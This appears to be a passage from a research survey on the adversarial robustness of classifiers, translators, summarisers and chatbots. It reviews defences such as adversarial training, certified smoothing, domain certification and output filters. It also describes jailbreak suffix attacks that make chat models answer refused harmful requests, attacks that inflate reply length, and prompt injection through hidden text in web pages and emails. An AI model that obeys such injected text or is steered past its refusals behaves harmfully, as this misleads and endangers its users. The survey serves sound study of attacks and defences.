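In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used the same attacks on classifiers and chat models. They turned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers for up to six tasks, including detecting spam and judging film reviews. They also tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models would refuse harmful requests. Each attack added a short string of tokens to the end of the text. An attack on a classifier succeeded if a correct label became wrong, and an attack on a chat model succeeded if, according to a judge based on GPT-4o, the model answered a request it had previously refused.

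Larger classifiers were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, the attack success rate rose as models grew from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. When the task was to say which of two words was longer, size made no difference. Chat models' refusals, by contrast, became steadily more robust with size. Howe and colleagues attribute this contrast to safety training, which the chat models had and the classifiers did not, so it is not evidence that generators benefit more from size. They also used stronger attacks on some tasks than on others, so the tasks can't be ranked by success rate.

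Their main results on computing power and adversarial training cover only the classifiers. Attack success rates rose smoothly as the attacker used more computing power, with no level at which a model became safe. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced the success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds took it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computing power overall, because each round used more.

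Training against GCG also helped protect models against BEAST, a weaker attack that doesn't use the target's gradients. When the attacker inserted the tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept much less. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

Howe and colleagues then compared the computing power that attackers and defenders need. To keep the attack's success rate on spam at 2%, an attacker needed less than twice as much computing power each time the defender doubled theirs, so attackers had the advantage at every model size. The advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continues, very large models could eventually take more computing power to attack than to defend. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue or whether chatbots follow the same pattern.

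### One attacker for classifiers and chatbots

The most direct comparison so far is *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), though its two halves measure different things. They trained a small language model to suggest replacement tokens, rewarding it whenever a replacement lowered the target model's confidence in the right answer. The attack needs no gradients from the target. It deletes each token in turn to find the ones that matter most, then tries the suggested replacements for those tokens.

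The classifiers were versions of BERT that predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After the attack, they classified only 0.8% to 2.0% of texts correctly. The attack changed between 3% and 5% of the tokens and needed 13 to 16 queries on average.

For the chat models, Chen and colleagues used a standard set of harmful requests. One of two automatic judges decided whether each reply was safe:

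| Chat model | Replies still safe, judged by Llama Guard | Replies still safe, judged by OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.5% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.6% | 84.0% |

The chatbots appeared much more robust than the classifiers, but they were tested differently. Any wrong label counted as a successful attack on BERT, while an attack on a chatbot succeeded only if it produced harmful text. Chen and colleagues trained the attacker directly against each BERT classifier, but for the chatbots they trained it against Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and relied on the attack to transfer. BERT also dates from 2018 and had no training to withstand attacks.

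The choice of attack matters as well. Llama Guard rated 77.6% of GPT-5.4-mini's replies safe under an existing attack, which has a language model rephrase the whole request, and 92.6% safe under the new one. OpenAI's service gave the reverse order, rating 97.0% safe under the existing attack and 84.0% under the new one. Because which attack appears stronger depends on the judge, these figures can't be used to determine whether a chatbot is more robust than a classifier.

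Pandey and Bhujang's security-log experiment, which used one model for both tasks, had the opposite result under its broad definition of failure, with summaries failing more often than labels. Tamber and colleagues avoided the problem of defining failure by attacking only models that score texts. Two of their three kinds of attack counted as successful when an irrelevant or rejected text outranked a better one, which a program can check whatever the subject.

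### Making a generator write too much

A generator can also fail by writing too much. An ordinary classifier computes one set of scores, so the amount of computation depends on the length of the input. A generator keeps writing until it picks an end token or reaches a limit set by the developer, and each extra token takes more computation. If the end token has a probability of 1/15 at every step, the average output has 15 tokens, and halving that probability doubles the average length.

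DGSlow, an attack on chatbots that Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Multi-Objective Adversarial Attack on Dialogue Generation*, describe, uses gradients to push that probability down. If zₜ(end) is the end token's score at position t, it minimises

L = Σₜ ( zₜ(end) − z̄ₜ )

where z̄ₜ is the average score of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A second loss makes the expected reply less probable, so the chatbot tends to wander off the subject as well. The attack changes at most five words of the user's latest message and leaves the earlier conversation alone. It discards edits that add grammatical errors or move the sentence's vector too far from the original.

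Li and colleagues tested an attack on three small models, using four collections of conversations. Replies averaged 11 to 16 tokens before the attack and 22 to 39 afterwards, becoming 1.6 to 2.6 times as long depending on the model and collection. The largest increase, from 15.2 to 38.8 tokens, was for T5 on conversations about emotional experiences. They also adapted NMTSloth, an attack designed to lengthen the output of translation systems, which produced replies of 21 to 36 tokens. Attacks that aimed only to make the replies wrong seldom lengthened them much.

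In one example, the user changed the subject to food. The attack replaced "talk" with "think" and "love" with "like", and the chatbot added a sentence about how much it talks in online chat rooms.

The reported success rates, from 48% to 98%, are a poor measure of how much worse the replies became. An attack counted as successful if the reply matched the reference reply even slightly less well, provided the edited message was similar enough to the original. On the same emotional conversations, messages edited to attack one model also succeeded against another in 47% to 67% of cases, and the replies averaged 19 to 26 tokens.

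Li and colleagues did not measure time, energy or money, and a 39-token reply costs almost nothing. The damage could be greater for a service that allows replies of thousands of tokens, though a cap on length limits it. Classifiers are also open to this kind of attack if they are language models that write out their reasoning before choosing a label, because an attacker could try to lengthen the reasoning.

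### Four kinds of system compared

The evidence doesn't show that generators are easier or harder to attack than classifiers in general. Forcing a generator to write one exact sentence is harder than making a classifier return a chosen label, but few attackers need an exact sentence. Getting a generator to produce any harmful text can be easy or hard, depending on the model, the attack and how harm is judged. The consequences differ more clearly, because people can check a label more easily than a translation. An attacker who writes part of a conversation or document also has more freedom than one who is limited to swapping synonyms.

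| System | What counts as failure | Who can detect it | What the attacker controls | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A wrong label | Anyone who reads the input | The wording of the input, or some training examples | Chen and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy to between 0.8% and 2.0% |
| Translator | Reversed, missing or invented meaning | Someone who knows both languages, which most users don't | The source text, or web pages that developers train on | Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed a word's translation in 72.91% of cases without changing the word itself |
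| Summariser | A missing fact, a slant or an added claim | Anyone who reads the source, which few users do | One document, including any text hidden in it | Verma and Yadav's hidden instructions worked on 16% of web pages with one model and 29% with another |
| Chatbot | An offensive, dangerous or needlessly long reply | The user, or only the provider if the user is the attacker | The user's messages, or a document that the chatbot reads | Chen and colleagues got unsafe replies to between 7% and 89% of harmful requests, depending on the model and judge |

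## Defences for classifiers and for generators

Researchers developed most adversarial defences for classifiers, where a harmless edit leaves the correct label unchanged. A generator can have many correct outputs for the same input, and even a small edit to that input can change which ones are correct. Most of these defences therefore need changes before they work on a generator, and some become much less effective.

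### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single objective for image classifiers:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is an input, y is its correct label, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to lower that worst loss. If three allowed edits to a review give losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.1, training tries to lower the loss of 2.1.

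If the loss under the worst allowed change is small, no allowed change can fool the model. In practice the search may miss the worst change, so a low training loss doesn't prove the model is robust. Mądry and colleagues' best models kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% on small colour photographs. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) point out in *S-GBT* that, for text, searching through possible word swaps also makes training slow.

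The formula keeps y fixed while x changes. That is reasonable for a sentiment label, because a review that changes from "good" to "great" is still positive, but a reference translation of "good" becomes slightly wrong. Larger changes do more damage, and Michel and colleagues found that a translator trained on unrestricted edits performed worse than one trained without adversarial examples.

Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019) adapted the method to translation in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*. During training, they altered both the source sentence and the partial translation that the decoder reads. (A different Cheng led the work on Seq2Sick.)

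For the source, they picked a share of the words at random, usually a quarter. A language model listed the ten likeliest words for each position, and the attack chose the one whose vector lay most nearly in the direction of the gradient. They then altered some of the preceding words in the correct translation, favouring those that depended most on the edited source words. From the altered source x′ and the altered preceding words z′, the model had to predict the original translation y, with the loss

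−log P(y | x′, z′)

The altered preceding words train the model to recover from its own mistakes, so they should reduce the exposure bias that Wang and Sennrich later linked to hallucinations.

The method improved translations even of unaltered text. BLEU rose by an average of 2.25 points from Chinese into English, with a largest gain of 2.8 on one test set. From English into German, it rose by 1.6 points. Most of the improvement came from altering the translation. Compared with a model that had the same additional language-model training, altering only the source added 0.15 points, altering only the translation added 1.18, and altering both added 1.87.

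When Cheng and colleagues replaced 15% of the source words with similar ones, their model scored 39.89, compared with 35.71 for an ordinary Transformer. The model already had more than half of that lead on clean text. The test is also weak evidence of robustness to a determined attacker, because the replacements were random rather than chosen to do the most harm.

The method does not fully solve the problem of the fixed reference either. Cheng and colleagues introduce their work with a Chinese sentence in which "he" becomes "she". Both words are likely in that position, so the language model could suggest either. But the reference translation still has "he", so a model trained on that pair would learn to mistranslate the pronoun.

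A safer choice is to use edits that leave the intended meaning clear. In *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) changed the grammatical forms of words, as in "you bring us happy", to imitate non-native speakers' mistakes. They wanted to protect systems that translate speech directly into text in another language. Producing altered speech for training is expensive, so they used altered text instead.

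They first trained a model to give a spoken word and its written form similar vectors. In a second stage, they took the vectors for a spoken sentence, replaced those of some words with the vectors of wrongly inflected written forms, and trained the model to produce the original translation. In the main test, this raised BLEU under attack by an average of 3.4 points over four language pairs. For a version built on NLLB, the gain was 4.4 points. These are the average scores for that version:

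| Training | Altered synthetic speech | Unaltered synthetic speech | Original recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.6 | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| With altered speech | 28.9 | 29.9 | 25.4 |
| With altered text | 27.0 | 32.2 | 27.7 |

Training on altered speech gave the most protection but lowered the score on the original recordings by 2.5 points. Training on altered text gave about two thirds as much protection with almost no loss, though in the main test the loss was somewhat higher, at 0.9 points compared with the ordinary model. Issam and colleagues searched for harmful word forms on the text-translation part of a system and tested every model on the same altered recordings. They did not search for new errors that the improved model was still vulnerable to, or test other kinds of edit. Howe and colleagues' classifiers lost much of their protection when the attacker put the same kind of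 text in a different place.

### Certificates from votes

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing produces a certificate. A classifier labels many randomly altered copies of the input, and the majority vote decides.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applies randomised smoothing to word swaps. In each copy of a sentence, words are replaced at random from lists of related words. Synonyms have overlapping lists, so if an attacker swaps a word for its synonym, most of the random copies could still have come from the original sentence.

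Suppose that 1,000 randomly altered copies of a review produce 900 votes for "positive" and 100 for "negative". The attacker may replace three words, and each word shares at least 90% of its list of possible replacements with any synonym. The chance that all three random replacements come from the shared parts is 0.9³, or about 0.73, so the attack can move each label's share of the vote by at most 0.27. "Positive" can fall from 0.90 to 0.63 and "negative" can rise from 0.10 to 0.37, so the label can't change. If the lists shared only 80%, the shares could move by 0.49, and the label could not be certified. Because the votes come from a sample of the possible copies, the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of statistical confidence.

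An ordinary BERT classifier labelled 91% of film reviews correctly, but only 20.1% after an attack with TextFooler. With smoothing, Ye and colleagues could certify a correct label for 87.35% of reviews, even if an attacker replaced every word with a synonym from the researchers' table. Longer synonym lists make the vote more stable but the copies less faithful to the original. For a smaller classifier, accuracy on clean text was 88.5% with lists of up to 20 words, 88.1% with up to 100 and 67.5% with up to 1,000. Certified accuracy rose from 65.6% to 81.2%, then fell to 65.1%.

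Other certificates calculate directly how far a classifier's scores can move. Bouri and colleagues limit both the slope of each score, M, and the rate at which that slope can change, T. In one dimension, shifting the input by d changes a score by at most

M · d + ½ · T · d²

With M = 2, T = 4 and d = 0.1, the limit on how far each score can move is 0.22. A label that leads its rival by more than 0.44 is therefore safe, even if the two scores move towards each other by the full amount. Training that keeps both quantities small gave a certified accuracy of 90.7% on one set of texts, but Bouri and colleagues derived the method only for two older designs, LSTMs and convolutional networks.

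Bouri and colleagues note that many certified defences assume the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use. Their guarantees do not cover substitute words missing from the defender's synonym list, or added sentences.

A generator poses a more basic problem, because its correct answers rarely match word for word. Suppose a translator receives ten altered copies of "Do not give this medicine to children". Six translations keep the warning, each in different words, and four are identical and leave out "not". In a vote over whole sentences, the dangerous translation wins with four votes, because each correct translation gets only one. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, call smoothing "essentially useless" if every different sentence counts as a separate class.

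They propose using another language model to group answers with the same meaning before counting. The warning would then win by six votes to four. If the grouping model makes errors at a rate ε, and q is the share of votes it counts for the winning meaning, the true share is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With q = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, for example, p is 0.875. The formula assumes that the grouping model errs equally often in both directions, but it may not. If it often mistakes a sentence without "not" for a paraphrase of the warning, and seldom makes the opposite mistake, it can overstate the support for the correct answer. Seferis and colleagues also certified robustness only to small changes to images, in models that write answers to questions about pictures, and left changes to the question's wording for later work.

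Voting on keywords avoids the need to compare whole answers. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a question-answering system that divides the web pages it finds into groups and writes a separate answer from each, so a malicious page can corrupt only the answer from its own group. The system then counts how many answers contain each keyword. "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest", for example, both count as votes for "Everest". It keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers and writes a final answer from those, without looking at the pages again.

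Without an attack, the method correctly answered 71% of a set of questions about recent news, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. Xiang and colleagues could certify that 38% of answers would be correct whatever an attacker wrote on a limited number of pages. Most of their tests assumed one malicious page in ten. The success rate of direct attacks, including prompt injection, fell from over 90% to about 10%. The method needs more good pages than bad ones, and its use of keywords suits questions about names and dates better than warnings whose meaning depends on "not".

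Seferis et al. and Xiang et al. certify against altered inputs, whereas Ghitu and Wicker certify against poisoned training data by taking a vote on each token.

### Keeping a chatbot on its subject

A company may care less about the exact wording of its health chatbot's replies than about whether the chatbot can give advice on tax fraud. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that limits the probability of such off-topic replies, whatever the user writes.

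Their system adds a small guide model, trained only on text about the permitted subject. The large model L reads the user's prompt x and writes a reply y of N tokens. The guide G computes how probable the reply would be as a text on the permitted subject, without seeing the prompt. The system shows the reply only if

log₂( L(y | x) / G(y) ) ≤ k · N

Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer. If L gives a reply a probability more than 2^(kN) times the guide's, the system rejects it. The probability of any reply that gets through therefore has a limit:

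P(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the prompt, so no prompt can raise the limit. For a reply of ten tokens, with k = 2 and T = 1, 2^(kN) is about a million. If the guide gives each token of an off-topic reply a probability of 0.01, G(y) is 10⁻²⁰ and the limit is about 10⁻¹⁴. If it gives each token of an on-topic reply a probability of 0.3, the limit is about 6, which doesn't restrict the reply because a probability can't exceed 1.

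Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. When they set it to reject 10% of on-topic texts, 95% of the off-topic texts had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. Stricter limits lowered the medical system's score on a standard test from 73.4% to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% with 10⁻¹⁰, because the system rejected more correct answers.

The guarantee limits the probability of each off-topic reply separately, not the probability of getting any off-topic reply. If there are a trillion possible replies about tax fraud, each with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the limits add up to 100, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues suggest that a company answering ten requests a second could choose a limit of about 10⁻⁹ if it can tolerate one off-topic reply a year, but that calculation holds only for a single reply, not for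 the whole set. They also checked the limit only on a sample of off-topic texts, since nobody can list them all.

A reply can stay on the subject and still be false. The guide model is small and, as Emde and colleagues acknowledge, usually can't tell apart similar sentences with opposite meanings. It also doesn't take the question into account. In their example, a tax chatbot could answer "Once a year" to someone who asks how often to shower. This method would do little to protect a medical translation system, because a leaflet with a reversed warning is still a medical text.

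### Filters on the output

A developer can leave the generator unchanged and check its replies with a filter. The filter is itself a classifier, so attacks on classifiers work on it too. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) describes a classifier that recognised a comment as toxic when it compared someone's observations to those of imbeciles. After an attack replaced "observations" with "terms", the classifier labelled the comment harmless.

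Furniturewala and Zubiaga trained versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, and ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities. They then compared several defences, including switching off the two attention heads that contributed most to the errors, adversarial training with small shifts to the word vectors, and adding texts altered by attacks to the training data.

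| Classifier | Clean text, no repair | Attacked text, no repair | Attacked text, best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9% | 0% | 66.0% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5% | 0% | 73.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% | 0.2% | 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% | 0% | 58.9% |

Accuracy fell to zero partly because of how the researchers chose the attacked texts. They appear to have kept only the texts on which the attack had already succeeded, between 33% and 69% of those they tried. On all the Jigsaw texts they attacked, accuracy would have been roughly 62% for RoBERTa and 27% for BERT, which is still a serious loss for BERT.

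The 95% accuracy on clean text is also less impressive than it looks, because only 7.9% of those comments were toxic. A filter that labelled every comment harmless would have scored about 92%. On a test with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, the two Jigsaw classifiers scored 78% and 80%.

Switching off two heads, the best repair for Jigsaw, may make a filter worse at catching toxic comments. Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that these heads mainly detect toxic text. Without them the classifier labels more comments harmless, which is correct for most of this test set. When they made 90% of the test comments toxic, the same repair lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on clean text by almost 37 percentage points. They also tested the repaired classifiers on attacks made against the originals, so an attacker who knew about the repair might do better.

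Filtering a generator's output makes the attacker's task harder because the attacker can't edit the reply directly and has to find a prompt that makes the generator write something the filter will miss. Keeping the filter private also helps. Attacks made on BERT and RoBERTa transferred to Llama Guard 2, a larger safety classifier, at most 15% of the time, whereas attacking Llama Guard 2 directly succeeded 80.5% of the time.

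A toxicity filter will not catch a politely worded translation that gives the wrong dose of a drug. Catching that error requires a filter that compares the translation with its source, and such a filter needs many of the same abilities as the translator it checks.

### Separating instructions from data

Defences designed for classifiers do little against prompt injection. Developers instead train generators to treat the developer's instruction and the document differently. They mark each with reserved tokens, and remove those tokens from incoming documents so that an attacker can't forge them. The training examples include documents that contain commands, paired with outputs that carry out only the developer's task.

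A related method trains the model to rank the sources of instructions. The model should follow the developer's instruction over a conflicting request from the user, and should never follow instructions inside a document. Both methods are forms of adversarial training that use injected commands instead of word swaps. The right output depends on the task. A summariser can often leave out an injected command, but a translator that learned to skip commands would drop "Please reply by Friday" from an ordinary letter.

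OpenAI introduced a ranking of this kind in 2024 with GPT-4o mini, which Pandey and Bhujang later tested on security logs. Their direct commands mostly failed, but text that claimed to come from a security manager often succeeded. One would expect this if the model had learned to rank sources but still judged a source partly by what the text said about itself. The results include no comparison with the same model without that training, so they can't show how much the ranking helped.

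Training a model to rely less on part of its prompt can make it less useful when that part is right, as Sun and colleagues found when they trained a translation model to resist false definitions. An assistant trained to ignore all commands in documents would likewise fail when a user asks it to carry out the steps in a colleague's email.

Published defences of all these kinds have often looked strong until somebody designed an attack specifically against them. Xiang and colleagues say there are "countless examples" of this.

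### Checks outside the model

Some measures limit the harm even if an attack succeeds. The strictest is to constrain the output. A hospital could have professionals translate fifty standard discharge instructions and limit the model to choosing among them. The model could no longer invent a dose, and majority votes would work again because the answers would have fixed wording. But the model could still choose the wrong instruction, as Pandey and Bhujang's summariser sometimes did when limited to prewritten forms, and it would have nothing suitable for a patient with unusual needs.

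Summaries can link each statement to the passage meant to support it. These links help only if a person or program checks that the passage does support the statement. In the attack on Gemini's email summaries, a program that accepted only visible text as support would have found none for the password warning. Links don't show what a summary leaves out, and they make a false statement in the source look authoritative.

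A person who reads only the source language can check a translation by having it translated back. This often reveals a missing "not" or an invented sentence, but it misses errors that disappear on the way back. For example, a translator may mistake the bank of a river for a financial institution and write "Bank" in German, which translates back to "bank". The second translator may also guess what a garbled sentence meant and repair it, which hides the error. Conversely, a good translation can come back in different words and cause a false alarm.

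Human review can catch all these errors, but for translation it requires someone who knows both languages. Random checks are also a poor way to find rare failures. Wu, Liu and colleagues found one confirmed hallucination in about 3,000 translations. At that rate, a reviewer who read one translation in a hundred would find about one failure for every 300,000 translations produced. Reviewers can find more by concentrating on texts where a mistake would do most harm, such as those with doses, warnings or threats. They have to select these texts using the source as well as the translation, because a translation that has lost its warning no longer looks like it needs checking.
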